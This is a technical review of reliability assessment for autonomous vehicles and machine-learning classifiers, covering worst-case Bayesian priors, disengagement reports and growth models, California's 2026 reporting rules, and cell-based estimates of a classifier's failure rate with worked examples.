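After one mishap, the worst-case confidence falls to zero and stays there, as it did after a death when the floor was zero. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage, because when a supposedly fault-free product fails, engineers normally withdraw it and then either fix it or show that the fault is tolerable, which amounts to a new argument.

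This reaction is reasonable early on. If a car is supposed to have fewer than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, an accident in the first 100,000 is a strong warning sign. But a car that exactly meets that target has about a 10% chance of an accident in its first 10 million kilometres and a 50% chance in its first 70 million. Bishop and colleagues call their method inadequate for this middle period, when a mishap may be bad luck and there are too few mishaps for ordinary statistics.

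Salako and Muhammad's prior, which has one point in each range of the pfd, also gives the worst-case confidence in m further failure-free demands after any number of failures. If the record has no failures, the points are at the upper ends of the lower ranges and the lower ends of the higher ranges. The one range in between has its point at an interior value, which they find from the same condition that gave 94% above. If the record includes failures, the point in the lowest range is at zero, a value that the failures rule out.

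An assessor therefore needs at least three ranges to say anything after a failure. With only two, the failure rules out the lower one, and the upper one allows a pfd close to 1. Salako and Muhammad give an example with P_p = 0.9, in which the assessor also assigns 9% to pfds up to 10⁻⁶ and 0.9% to pfds between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. After one failure, the first two probabilities no longer support a claim, because the worst-case prior places both at a pfd of zero, which the failure rules out. The 0.9% still does. With enough failure-free operation, confidence that the next 10,000 demands will be failure-free can rise to at most 90.5%. If the top of the third range were 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻⁵, the limit would be 0.0045%.

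They also compare their results with a uniform prior's, for a target of 99% confidence in the next 46 demands. Under the uniform prior, a system needs 4,602 demands if none fails, 9,229 if one fails and 46,239 if nine fail. They then keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to a pfd below 10⁻⁶, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. The requirements rise to 46,861, 52,320 and 245,460 demands. These probabilities come from a prior that implausibly makes it almost certain that the pfd exceeds 10⁻⁴, so the figures show how much the requirements grow when the shape of that prior is left out and are no guide for a real system.

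After fixing a fault, a developer could discard the old record and start counting again. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright which found that it is more conservative to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing.

### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, a professor who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, argues in a talk abstract (Koopman, 2022, *SCSC Talk*) that expanding a fleet this way exposes road users to undue risk, whether developers rely on accumulated miles, phased deployment or "probably perfect" arguments, which correspond to P_p. The talk's outline, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), concludes that "safety testing" without a driver in the car is unsafe and that bootstrapping does not solve the problem.

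Under the formulas, the risk to road users comes from starting without a driving record. Before the first mile, the worst-case confidence is the prior confidence. In the public-road example, this is 80% for the first month, below the 90% that the decision-maker requires. The first clean miles would therefore have to be driven under safer conditions, such as on a test track or with a human ready to take over.

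Staging also does not change the average distance that faulty cars drive before their first mishap. If they cause one mishap per million kilometres, the first comes after a million kilometres on average, whether one car drives that distance or a hundred cars share it. Staging does give the developer more time to find the fault by other means, and it limits further harm if the company stops the fleet immediately after the mishap. The chance of an eventual mishap is still as high as 1 − P_p, which is 8% for the mine trucks.

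The tolerated risk is also large by human standards. In the public-road example, the decision-maker accepts up to a 10% chance of an accident over 39 vehicle-months, while a car at the benchmark rate of one accident in 100 million kilometres would have a 0.4% chance. A car known to be ten times as dangerous as the benchmark would have a 4% chance and so would meet the requirement. In slides for San Francisco's transport authority, Koopman (2023) lists as one of the industry's overstated claims the idea that future safety benefits justify taking chances now, and calls for a "do no harm" approach to deployment.

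His alternative is to build on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. A developer would expand operation when the argument justifies it and use road experience to check the argument. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment*, had already proposed basing deployment decisions on a combination of testing, engineering rigour, operational feedback and a transparent safety culture. If a car runs a red light and hits nobody, for example, its record of mishap-free miles is intact, but the event contradicts any claim in the safety case that the car obeys traffic signals.

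Bishop and colleagues can answer part of this. They let an assessor define a mishap as any violation of set safety limits, so the red light would count and reduce the confidence to zero. They also require confidence from verification and testing before any deployment, and say that their method does not "create evidence out of thin air". They present their method as a mathematical form of the incremental safety argument that Koopman and others advocate, and they thank him for comments on earlier versions.

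A safety case also leaves doubt, and the same three researchers later calculated its effect on risk. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) consider a system with a claimed pfd of 10⁻⁹, 99% confidence in that claim, and a pfd of at most 10⁻³ if the claim is wrong. The chance of an accident on the next demand could then be as high as about 10⁻⁵, ten thousand times the claimed figure. Almost all of this risk comes from the 1% doubt, so a stricter claim held with the same confidence would barely reduce it. They recommend that assessors add a fallback claim stating how bad the system could be if the main claim fails, and they support cautious deployment in small numbers.

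The 2022 method does not settle how much risk a company may impose on people who never agreed to the test, because the decision-maker chooses the required confidence. If the regulator in the public-road example applied a "do no harm" rule and accepted only the benchmark car's 0.4% risk over the next 39 vehicle-months, the assessor would need about 99% prior confidence instead of 80%, and the bound on the accident rate would have to be well below the human average.

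## What disengagement records can and cannot support

Fatal crashes are rare, but test fleets record disengagements far more often. A disengagement occurs when control passes from the automated driving system to a human driver during a test. Many companies' disengagement rates are public, but a falling rate is not necessarily evidence that a car is becoming safe enough.

### What companies reported to California

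From 2014, companies that tested autonomous vehicles on California's public roads had to send an annual report to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take over immediately. For each disengagement, the company reported the cause, the type of road, and whether the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated it. It also reported how many miles each vehicle had driven autonomously each month.

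Test vehicles covered more than 9 million miles in California between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). That figure excludes simulation, testing in other states and all driving under a deployment permit, so the disengagement reports do not cover commercial robotaxi services. The DMV also cautions that it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

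Researchers like disengagement data because disengagements are frequent. Zhao and colleagues (2019) estimated that Waymo's test cars had a median distance of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. At a constant rate, a median of 7,500 miles corresponds to an average of about 10,800. A fleet with that rate would have about 8,500 disengagements in the distance human drivers cover per death, and nearly 50 in the distance they cover per police-reported crash. Estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 events. Observing that many deaths at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, which is RAND's figure, while observing that many disengagements would take only about a million.

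### How reliability growth models work

Software engineers have long used software reliability growth models to predict failures in programs that developers are still fixing. These models assume that each fault causes failures at random times. After each failure, the developers try to fix the fault that caused it, then test until the program fails again. If the fixes work, the gaps between failures tend to grow. A growth model fits this trend and uses it to predict the next gap.

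The models differ in their assumptions, for example about how much each fault contributes to the failure rate, and none has proved the most accurate for every system. Zhao and colleagues therefore ran several models on the same data, compared each model's past forecasts with what happened next, and corrected the forecasts for the errors. They consider these checks especially important for autonomous vehicles, because outside assessors know too little about how learning changes a car to choose the right model in advance.

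Banerjee and colleagues had already studied the trend with simpler statistics. In three years of road-testing data, they found that disengagements per mile fell as companies drove more, but still missed the manufacturers' targets after millions of miles.

### The fit to Waymo's data

Zhao and colleagues used PETERS, a toolset that includes eight growth models, to analyse 51 months of Waymo's reports, which contained 528 disengagements. After each disengagement, a model predicted the median number of miles to the next one, using only the distances between earlier disengagements.

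The reports gave only monthly totals, but the models use the distance between successive disengagements. The researchers placed each month's disengagements at random over that month's miles, and repeated this to check how much the random placement affected the results. An average month had about ten disengagements, so the data can show a trend over months or years but no finer pattern. A model's accuracy score also partly reflects how well it fits this randomly generated spacing.

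At first, the Goel-Okumoto model predicted longer gaps between disengagements than the others, and two models associated with Littlewood predicted shorter ones. To find out which were wrong, Zhao and colleagues calculated the probability each model had assigned to a gap no longer than the one that then occurred. If a model is well calibrated, this probability is below 10% in a tenth of cases, below 50% in half, and so on. Most models were systematically too optimistic or too pessimistic, and the Musa-Okumoto model did best.

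Recalibration uses these past errors to correct later forecasts. If 70% of the actual gaps were shorter than a model's predicted median, the model is too optimistic, and the corrected forecast gives a 70% chance, instead of 50%, that the next gap will be shorter than its predicted median. In the Waymo data, recalibration greatly reduced the bias of most models and brought their predictions closer together, although it made the Musa-Okumoto model slightly more pessimistic.

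A model can be well calibrated and still give vague forecasts, so the researchers also compared the models' overall accuracy. For each gap between disengagements, they divided the probability density that one model had given the observed distance by the density that another had given it, then multiplied these ratios together. If one model's density is 5% higher for every gap, the product reaches about 130 after 100 gaps. After the 400th disengagement, four of the five models shown were about equally accurate. The fifth, the recalibrated Goel-Okumoto model, was less accurate and still too optimistic. The estimate of 7,000 to 8,000 miles comes from the other four.

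Zhao and colleagues recommend such forecasts for planning road tests. A company could use them to estimate how many interventions its test drivers will make over the next few months. But Zhao and colleagues warn that the model with the best record so far may not stay the best as more data arrive.

### Why the trend is not a safety claim

Many disengagements are near misses, and Zhao and colleagues agree that studying them helps engineers correct flaws before they cause accidents. But Zhao and colleagues object to using the disengagement rate as a measure of safety.

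A growth model predicts the next disengagement, but a regulator who wants to know about deaths also needs the fraction of disengagements that would have been fatal if nobody had taken over. At one disengagement per 10,800 miles, a driverless version of the car would match the human fatality rate only if this fraction were at most about one in 8,500. By the classical formula, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 25,000 disengagements, none of which would have been fatal. At 10,800 miles each, that is 275 million miles, the same as RAND's figure. The disengagement rate cancels out, so more frequent disengagements would not shorten the test. An assessor could shorten it with other evidence of how dangerous each disengagement was, such as a simulation of what the car would have done, but the safety claim would then depend on the simulation.

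The calculation also assumes that drivers take over exactly when they need to. But the reported count includes unnecessary interventions, since drivers may take over because they don't trust the car to handle an unfamiliar traffic pattern or because the ride is uncomfortable. The count also omits dangerous situations that neither the car nor the driver noticed, where only luck prevented a crash.

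These errors change over time, so they can distort the trend as well as the level. Zhao and colleagues expect drivers to get worse at intervening as the car improves, because they pay less attention and trust the car more. Suppose a car creates 100 dangerous situations per million miles and its driver catches 95% of them. A later version creates 60, but its less attentive driver catches only 70%. Recorded interventions fall by 56%, from 95 to 42, while dangerous situations fall by only 40%. The number the driver misses rises from 5 to 18.

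Treating the disengagement rate as a safety score also gives companies an incentive to lower it in the easiest way. If 90 out of every 100 disengagements concern ride comfort, a company could cut the rate by 90% without preventing any dangerous situations. It could also test on easier roads or encourage drivers to wait longer before taking over.

Even an accurate trend in dangerous situations would not show whether the version now on the road is safe, because the trend covers many updates and some of them may have made the car worse. Zhao and colleagues point out that a growth model cannot detect such a change until the next failure arrives surprisingly early. Even then, one early failure is weak evidence. If an update made Waymo's test cars disengage ten times as often, the next disengagement would come after about 1,080 miles on average. At the old rate, a gap that short would occur about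 10% of the time, so it would take several short gaps to show that the rate had changed.

A growth model also assumes that fixes generally work. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis after its software failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November because they had again entered active construction zones, despite corrective actions after similar incidents in May. This recurrence does not show that Waymo's software became less safe overall, but it does show why an assessor cannot assume that a fix has removed a known fault.

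### When a growth model could supply a prior

Zhao and colleagues see one suitable role for growth models in a safety argument, supplying the prior belief for a CBI calculation. They identify practical difficulties with the data and the forecasts.

Accidents are too rare to show a trend, so the assessor would need data on dangerous situations caused by the car. They would start from disengagement logs, remove the unnecessary interventions and add the dangerous situations that the driver missed. Zhao and colleagues think better monitoring and log analysis might make this possible.

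The model would also have to give a confidence level for a failure rate, because CBI requires one. A forecast of the distance to the next failure is not enough. For example, a median of 7,500 miles fits a car known to disengage once every 10,800 miles on average, but it also fits a car that is equally likely to average one disengagement every 5,000 miles or one every 30,000. An assessor's confidence that the rate is below one in 20,000 miles would be zero in the first case and 50% in the second.

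Finally, the model's high-confidence bounds would have to be reliable. If a model gives a series of 99% confidence bounds, about 99% of them should hold, or more if the model is conservative. Researchers have rarely checked growth models at these levels. Waymo's 528 disengagements would allow a rough check, since about 5 bounds should fail if the 99% figure is accurate and about 16 if the true figure is 97%. If only one disengagement in ten involved real danger, only about 53 dangerous events would be available for the check. On average, 0.5 bounds would then fail for the accurate model and 1.6 for the overconfident one, a difference too small to detect.

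Such a prior would suit claims about dangerous situations better than claims about deaths, because no record of this kind could by itself justify 90% confidence in a pfm of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. Suppose a well-calibrated model gave 90% confidence that a car causes at most one dangerous situation per 100,000 miles, and the company wanted to claim at most one per 10,000 with 95% confidence. CBI would then require about 8,300 miles without a dangerous situation, compared with 30,000 under the classical formula.

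The prior would still depend on the latest update resembling earlier ones. If the model's forecasts have stayed accurate through a series of updates, its calibration record already reflects how often ordinary updates go wrong. After a new kind of change, such as a different architecture, the assessor would need separate evidence to support confidence that the new version is no worse.

### What California replaced the reports with

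California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 that end disengagement reporting. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and that they included precautionary and routine interventions. The industry had opposed any expansion of the reports and argued that other measures relate more directly to safety. Zhao and colleagues describe both unnecessary interventions and necessary ones that drivers miss, but the DMV's reasons cover only the unnecessary ones.

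The DMV also describes the old rule more broadly than its text, which covered only technology failures and takeovers required for safety. If companies' interpretations of the definition differed this much, their counts measured different things.

California DMV's *Order to Adopt* sets out the events that companies must report each month during testing. The new reports become mandatory 120 days after the rules take effect, which would be 26 August 2026 if the rules took effect on the day of approval.

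| Event | What companies must report | Test vehicles covered |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | With a test driver |
| Vehicle immobilisation | A vehicle stops and a person has to get it moving again | Driverless |
| Hard braking | The system brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses at least 3 m/s (about 7 mph), on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more | Both |

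Companies must also report their test mileage every month and send the DMV the crash reports they file with the federal road safety regulator. In February, the DMV proposed collecting mileage, system failures and immobilisations from commercial deployment, which the disengagement reports had never covered.

The system-failure reports come closer to the cleaned data that a growth model would need. They give the date and time of each failure, so researchers would no longer have to assign random times to a month's events. Companies must report a failure even if their simulations predict that it would have been harmless. But a failure enters the record only if the test driver takes over, so the reports still omit dangers that the driver misses. It is also unclear whether a neural network's misreading of a scene counts as a malfunction when all its hardware and software are running normally.

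Companies can measure hard braking without human judgement, and in the same way with or without a driver in the car. They must report the type of object that triggered the braking, or that the system recognised none, which would help researchers identify needless stops. A high count may still reflect other drivers' mistakes, and a car that fails to detect a pedestrian may not brake at all.

The fields listed for these monthly reports do not include the software version, although the DMV can ask for it when it investigates an incident. Without the version, outside researchers cannot link a change in the failure rate to a particular release, so they cannot test whether updates follow the trend.

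The new rules also require 50,000 test miles at each stage before a company can deploy light vehicles, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Even with no failures, 50,000 miles would give 95% classical confidence only that the car fails less than once in about 16,700 miles. The requirement sets a minimum amount of experience, and the statistical argument for safety has to come from elsewhere. Companies must also submit a safety case.

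Waymo's construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in a crash record. A similar event during testing might not appear in the new monthly reports unless the car braked hard or got stuck, or a test driver took over. A police officer who saw it could issue a notice of noncompliance, which the company would have to send to the DMV within 72 hours.

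## Estimating a classifier's failure rate from robustness results and an operational profile

Disengagement and system-failure reports describe whole vehicles, but a developer can also assess a neural network by itself. For a classifier that labels camera images, the pfd is the chance that it mislabels an image chosen at random from real use. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to estimate the pfd from robustness tests and a record of use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to larger images and tried it on robots.

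### Why test accuracy and robustness are not failure rates

The usual measure of a classifier is its test error, the share of labelled test images it gets wrong. This estimates the pfd only if the test images follow the operational profile, meaning each kind of image is as common in the test set as in use. But developers usually collect balanced datasets, because they want good performance on every category. Suppose a classifier mislabels 10% of foggy images and 0.1% of clear ones. A test set with equal numbers of each gives an error of about 5%, but on a car where 1% of images are foggy, the error would be about 0.2%.

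The size of the test set also limits the pfd that can be claimed. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 10,000 test images. Even if a classifier labelled all of them correctly, the classical formula would support only a claim that its pfd is below 3 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence.

Robustness results have a different weakness, which is that a robust classifier can still be wrong. A classifier is robust at an input if small changes to that input don't change its output. Testers look for an adversarial example, a slightly altered input that receives a different label, or try to prove that none exists nearby. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels every image "dog", which is perfectly robust but useless. They therefore count only robustness to the correct label, which the literature calls astuteness.

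Even when the label is correct, a robustness result covers only the region around one input, and users may never send anything like it. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, illustrates this with Adams's study of IBM software, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults would lower the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would lower it by 0.2. Like a count of bugs, a count of adversarial examples leaves out how often users trigger them.

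### The four steps

The method starts from an identity. If an assessor divides all possible inputs into m cells that do not overlap, then

pfd = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ

Here wᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and sᵢ is the probability that the classifier mislabels an input from that cell. The weights w describe the operational profile, and the failure shares s come from robustness testing.

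First, the assessor chooses cells small enough that every input in a cell has the same true label. Zhao and colleagues rely on Yang and colleagues' observation that, in real image datasets, images with different labels were always at least some minimum distance apart. Half of that distance was three to seven times the radius that robustness studies normally use. Zhao and colleagues' running example is a challenge from Siemens Mobility, in which the inputs are points in a unit square. Each point belongs to one of two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. The closest two points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so the researchers divided the square into 250 × 250 cells with sides of 0.004. No cell can hold two recorded points with different labels.

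The researchers estimate the weights using kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump over each recorded point and adds up the bumps to form a density. A cell's weight is the density at its centre multiplied by its area. To measure the uncertainty in the weights, they repeatedly draw new datasets at random from the recorded points and check how much each weight varies. Estimating the weights doesn't require the points to be labelled.

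The third step estimates the failure shares, and the procedure depends on what the cell contains.

- If a cell contains labelled points that agree, they give the cell its true label. The computer draws random points evenly from the cell and counts how many the classifier mislabels.
- If a cell contains no recorded points, the classifier labels random points from it, and the most common answer becomes the "true" label. Zhao and colleagues justify this by assuming that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell.
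- If labelled points in a cell disagree, the cell straddles the boundary between classes, and all of it counts as misclassified.

Finally, the assessor adds up the products of weights and shares. Treating all the estimates as independent, the variance of each product is

V(wᵢsᵢ) = sᵢ²V(wᵢ) + wᵢ²V(sᵢ) + V(wᵢ)V(sᵢ)

The variance of the total is the sum of these. If the total is approximately normal, a 97.5% upper bound on the pfd is the estimate plus 1.96 standard deviations.

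### A toy example with three cells

Suppose a classifier tells red traffic lights from green ones, and all its images fall into three cells. The assessor uses 1,000 recorded images to estimate the cells' weights and tests 1,000 random variations in each cell. The numbers are invented, and real cells would be far smaller.

| Cell | Recorded images | Weight w | Variations misclassified | Share s | Product |
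|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, ordinary daylight | 700 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| Green light, ordinary daylight | 280 | 0.28 | 5 | 0.005 | 0.0014 |
| Red light, low sun | 20 | 0.02 | 200 | 0.2 | 0.0040 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1 | | | 0.0061 |

The estimated pfd is 0.61%. Low sun accounts for 2% of the images and about two-thirds of the failures. An unweighted average of the three failure rates would be 6.9%, about eleven times the weighted estimate. On a road where low sun made up 5% of the images, the same classifier would have a pfd of about 1.2%.

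The variances of the three products sum to 1.74 × 10⁻⁶, which gives a standard deviation of 0.13 percentage points and an upper bound of 0.87%. Nearly half of the variance comes from uncertainty about how common low sun is, since the record has only 20 such images. Recording more journeys would reduce the variance, but testing more variations of those images would hardly help.

The rules for awkward cells can change the estimate more than the sampling error does. If the low-sun cell contained images of both red and green lights, all of it would count as misclassified and the estimate would rise to 2.2%. The vote can lower the estimate instead. If nobody has labelled an image from the low-sun cell and the classifier calls the red light green in 80% of the variations, the vote would make green the true label. The assessor would then record a failure share of 20% instead of 80%, and a pfd of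 0.61% instead of 1.8%. If the classifier called every variation green, the assessor would record no failures in the cell.

### Results on small datasets

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on the Siemens example and on two synthetic datasets, one sparse and one dense. The last column is calculated from their published time per cell, assuming one computer processes the cells one at a time.

| Dataset | Cells | Test error | Unweighted average of the failure shares | Estimated pfd | Published 97.5% upper bound | Computing time |
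|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.298% | 0.489% | 0.490% | 42 minutes |
| Sparse synthetic data | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.803% | 0.829% | 0.832% | 31 minutes |
| Dense synthetic data | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.474% | 0.525% | 0.525% | 2.8 hours |

In the Siemens example, most errors occur near the boundary between the classes, where the data are also densest. Weighting the cells therefore raises the estimate above the plain average. In the sparse dataset the profile is nearly flat, so the weights make little difference.

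The gap between the estimates and the test errors is harder to explain. For the sparse data, the test error is nearly ten times the estimated pfd. Zhao and colleagues take the low failure shares as a sign that these classifiers are robust. But they also assume that the data follow the operational profile, which would make the test error an unbiased estimate of the pfd. Unless the test sets were very small, the two figures cannot both be right. The vote is a likely cause because, apart from sampling error, it can understate an empty cell's failure share but cannot overstate it. The labelled cells' failure shares may also be too low if their labels come from the classifier's training points.

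The upper bounds are also suspiciously close to the estimates, within 0.4% of them in relative terms. Each bound equals the estimate plus 1.96 times the listed variance. Unless the listed variances are actually standard deviations, the calculation omits a square root, and the bounds should be 0.88%, 1.56% and 0.80%. The first two would still be far below the test errors.

Assuming that the errors in the cells' weights are independent narrows the bounds further. Suppose 400 cells contribute equally to the pfd and each weight is uncertain by 10%. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel and the total is uncertain by 0.5%, but if they all go in the same direction, it is uncertain by 10%. Neighbouring cells do share errors in this method, because each bump in the density is 0.2 wide, or 50 cells. Dong and colleagues concede that independence is hard to justify and assume it mainly to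 keep the mathematics tractable. They suggest that a Bayesian estimator with a joint prior over the cells could replace this assumption.

### From a square to an image

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so its input space has 784 dimensions, compared with two for a square. Dividing each pixel's brightness range into only four steps would create about 10⁴⁷² cells. No computer could test them all, and nearly all would contain no data.

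Zhao and colleagues therefore use a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. They compress each MNIST digit to 8 numbers and each CIFAR-10 image, a small colour photograph from one of ten categories, to 16. They estimate the weights in this compressed space and test only the cells with the largest weights. To be conservative, they suggest testing enough cells to cover 99% of use and counting the rest as misclassified, which would add at most one percentage point to the pfd. A less cautious assessor could assign the untested cells the average failure share of the tested ones.

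Dong and colleagues instead draw images at random from the dataset. They compress and rebuild each one with the autoencoder, then test the region around the rebuilt image, in which every pixel may change by up to 0.3 of the full brightness range for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10. Their estimate is the average share of failures across these regions, with each region weighted by its density in the compressed space. They treat the choice of images as the only important source of uncertainty and neglect errors in the weights and failure shares.

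Misclassifications inside a region can be extremely rare, so simple random sampling may find none. Both papers use a method by Webb and colleagues that estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It first finds the tenth of the variations that come closest to changing the label, then generates new variations at least as close, finds the closest tenth of those, and repeats. Multiplying the fractions from each stage gives the estimated probability. For one MNIST image, the estimated share of variations misclassified was 5.85 × 10⁻¹⁹, which takes about 19 stages to reach. Simple sampling would need more than 10¹⁸ variations to find one failure on average.

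| Classifier | Test error | pfd from the largest cells | pfd from sampled regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal training | 2.35% | 3.65% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.12% | not estimated | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 8.5% | 23.4% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.3% | not estimated | 9.7% |

On a computer with an Nvidia A100 graphics processor, Dong and colleagues' experiments took 0.43 seconds per region for MNIST and 6.74 seconds for CIFAR-10. At these rates, testing the first version's 170,000 MNIST cells takes about 20 hours, and testing its 23,000 CIFAR-10 cells takes about 43. The second version's 70,000 MNIST regions take about 8 hours, and its 25,000 CIFAR-10 regions take about 47.

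The two MNIST estimates for normal training differ by a factor of 77, although both papers report identical training and test errors and so presumably used the same classifier. The lower estimate is a fiftieth of the test error. Dong and colleagues attribute their low figure to very uneven weights, but the weighting itself looks doubtful. If the dataset follows the operational profile, as the method assumes, common images are already common among the regions drawn at random. Weighting each region by its density then counts the profile twice. In the toy example, this mistake would square the weights and reduce the estimated pfd from 0.61% to 0.17%. Rebuilt images may also be easier to classify than the originals, since the autoencoder removes detail.

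On CIFAR-10, adversarial training, which teaches a network on deliberately altered images, nearly doubled the test error but cut the estimated pfd by more than two-thirds. The estimate assumes that inputs are spread evenly over each region, so a typical input is an image with random noise of up to a tenth of the brightness range on every pixel. This gives an advantage to a classifier that copes with such noise, but the advantage would carry over to real use only if real cameras produce something similar. Dong and colleagues accept that real variation, such as changes in lighting, may follow another distribution, and say that assessors can use a different one if they have evidence for it.

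An assessor who can get enough labels can estimate the pfd more simply, without cells, votes or artificial noise, by having people label images drawn at random from real use and counting the classifier's errors. With a pfd of 0.5%, 10,000 labelled images would give an estimate accurate to within about 28%. The cell method needs fewer labels but more computing time, so it is most attractive when labels are expensive or failures are very rare. Showing a pfd below 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence would take three million labelled images without an error. But at that level the cell method depends almost entirely on its assumptions about noise and labels.

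### Underwater and ground vehicles

Dong and colleagues applied the method to a simulated underwater robot that inspects equipment such as pipelines. Its detector, a YOLOv3 network, looks for six objects, including a pipe, a gas tank and the cage where the robot docks. They used a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into an accident, to trace how a misclassification could bring the robot too close to the equipment. Such a tree can be used to convert a tolerable accident rate into a required pfd for the classifier. They suggested basing the tolerable rate on the performance of human divers and remote operators, but noted that there may be too little data on it.

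They compressed each 256 × 256 colour image to 8 numbers and tested regions with a radius of 0.06. They removed images that showed several objects, since a region must have one label. The second robot was Jackal, a real wheeled vehicle that had to recognise five traffic signs.

The paper presents both robots' failure rates only as curves, which level off as the number of sampled regions grows. It gives figures for average precision, a standard score for object detectors with a maximum of 1. Adversarial training lowered the underwater detector's average precision on test data from 0.92 to 0.85 and reduced its estimated pfd. For the ground vehicle, average precision fell from 0.99 to 0.80, and for the one-way sign from 0.99 to 0.52. Dong and colleagues concluded from the ground vehicle's results that adversarial training can make a classifier less reliable when it lowers ordinary accuracy too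 much.

The estimates cover only whether the detector classifies an object correctly when it first comes into view. The paper leaves errors in position, detection timing and tracking to future work, although any of these can cause a collision.

A third case study used CORONET, a decision tree that helps hospitals predict how severe COVID-19 will be in cancer patients. Dong and colleagues compared the cell method with 100,000 direct random samples and obtained equivalent estimates. The agreement supports the calculation but does not show that the assumed profile and labels match the patients a hospital will treat.

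### Where these models are conservative

Neither version of the cell model uses CBI or puts a prior on the failure rate. The table shows how each part is treated.

| Part of the model | Treatment | Conservative? |
|---|---|---|
| Cell weights | Kernel density estimate | No |
| Failure share of a labelled cell | Average over random samples | No |
| Label of an empty cell | Vote by the classifier | No, it can hide failures |
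| Cell with conflicting labels | Failure share of 1 | Yes |
| Image cells left untested | Failure share of 1, or the average of the tested cells | Only with the value 1 |
| Cell in which a verification tool can prove only part correct | Failure share equal to the unproved part | Yes, if the proof is sound |
| Total | Normal distribution | No |

Three rows contain worst-case values, but these account only for uncertainty about particular cells. The bound on the total accounts for sampling error but not for the possibility that an assumption is false. Dong and colleagues list the assumptions as separate claims in a safety case, where an assessor has to justify them.

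An earlier paper, *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020), did use a worst-case prior. Its method starts with the regions around known inputs in which a tool has proved that the classifier's output does not change. If inputs are spread evenly, the pfd is at most ε, the fraction of the input space outside these regions. But the tool may be faulty, and some inputs in a proved region may have a different true label. The assessor assigns these doubts probability 1 − θ, so that P(pfd ≤ ε) = θ, and then applies CBI to a record of operation.

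In the toy example, the ordinary estimator's normal curve has a mean of 0.61% and gives practically no probability to a pfd above 2%. Suppose an assessor instead assumes only that the pfd is at most 0.87% with 97.5% confidence. The worst-case prior puts the remaining 2.5% on a classifier that always fails, so the expected pfd is 3.3%, more than five times the ordinary estimate. After 100 correctly classified images from real use, the worst-case expected pfd drops to about 0.88%. CBI is much more pessimistic before operation, but a short failure-free record removes most of the difference. The 97.5% confidence would still be too high if the classifier's vote had hidden failures.

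### Changing profiles and uncertain labels

Assessors rarely know the operational profile before release. Dong and colleagues propose representing it with a dataset built from records of similar products, simulations and images from generative models, with experts adjusting the proportions. They consider this manageable because the dataset needs no labels. After release, the developer could update the density from incoming images and use a statistical detector to spot sudden changes.

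Even if the profile is wrong, the pfd is at most R times the estimate, provided that no kind of input is more than R times as common as the assessor estimated. If the share of low-sun images in the toy example rises from 2% to 5%, R is 2.5 and the bound is 1.5%, compared with an actual pfd of 1.2%. The bound is useless if the estimated profile left out a situation entirely, since R is then infinite.

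The assumption that each cell has one true label depends on the estimated distance between classes. This estimate is the smallest distance between differently labelled points in the data, so it can shrink but not grow as the developer collects more points. In the dense synthetic dataset, it was less than half the estimate for the sparse one. Dong and colleagues recommend monitoring it and redrawing the cells when it falls significantly. Until then, a cell that crosses the true boundary goes unnoticed unless it contains labelled points from both sides.

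They admit that relying on the vote for empty cells is a strong assumption if the classifier performs worse than random guessing in some regions. They suggest finding such regions by other means or paying people to label them. In an image application, most cells will always be empty because few combinations of pixels correspond to anything a camera could capture.

### Later work on profiles and language models

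Zhao revised part of this approach in 2026. He separates how often a demand occurs from how it varies when it does. Two photographs of the same sign that look identical to a person are two versions of one demand, and so are two wordings of the same request to a language model. A robustness estimate should describe the versions that users actually produce. He warns that a small distance between two inputs does not prove that they have the same correct answer, so an assessor has to establish this separately.

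He also warns that if the recorded images already contain the blur and noise of real use, adding more noise around each one counts the same risk twice. This criticism applies to the CIFAR-10 estimates unless the photographs are unusually clean.

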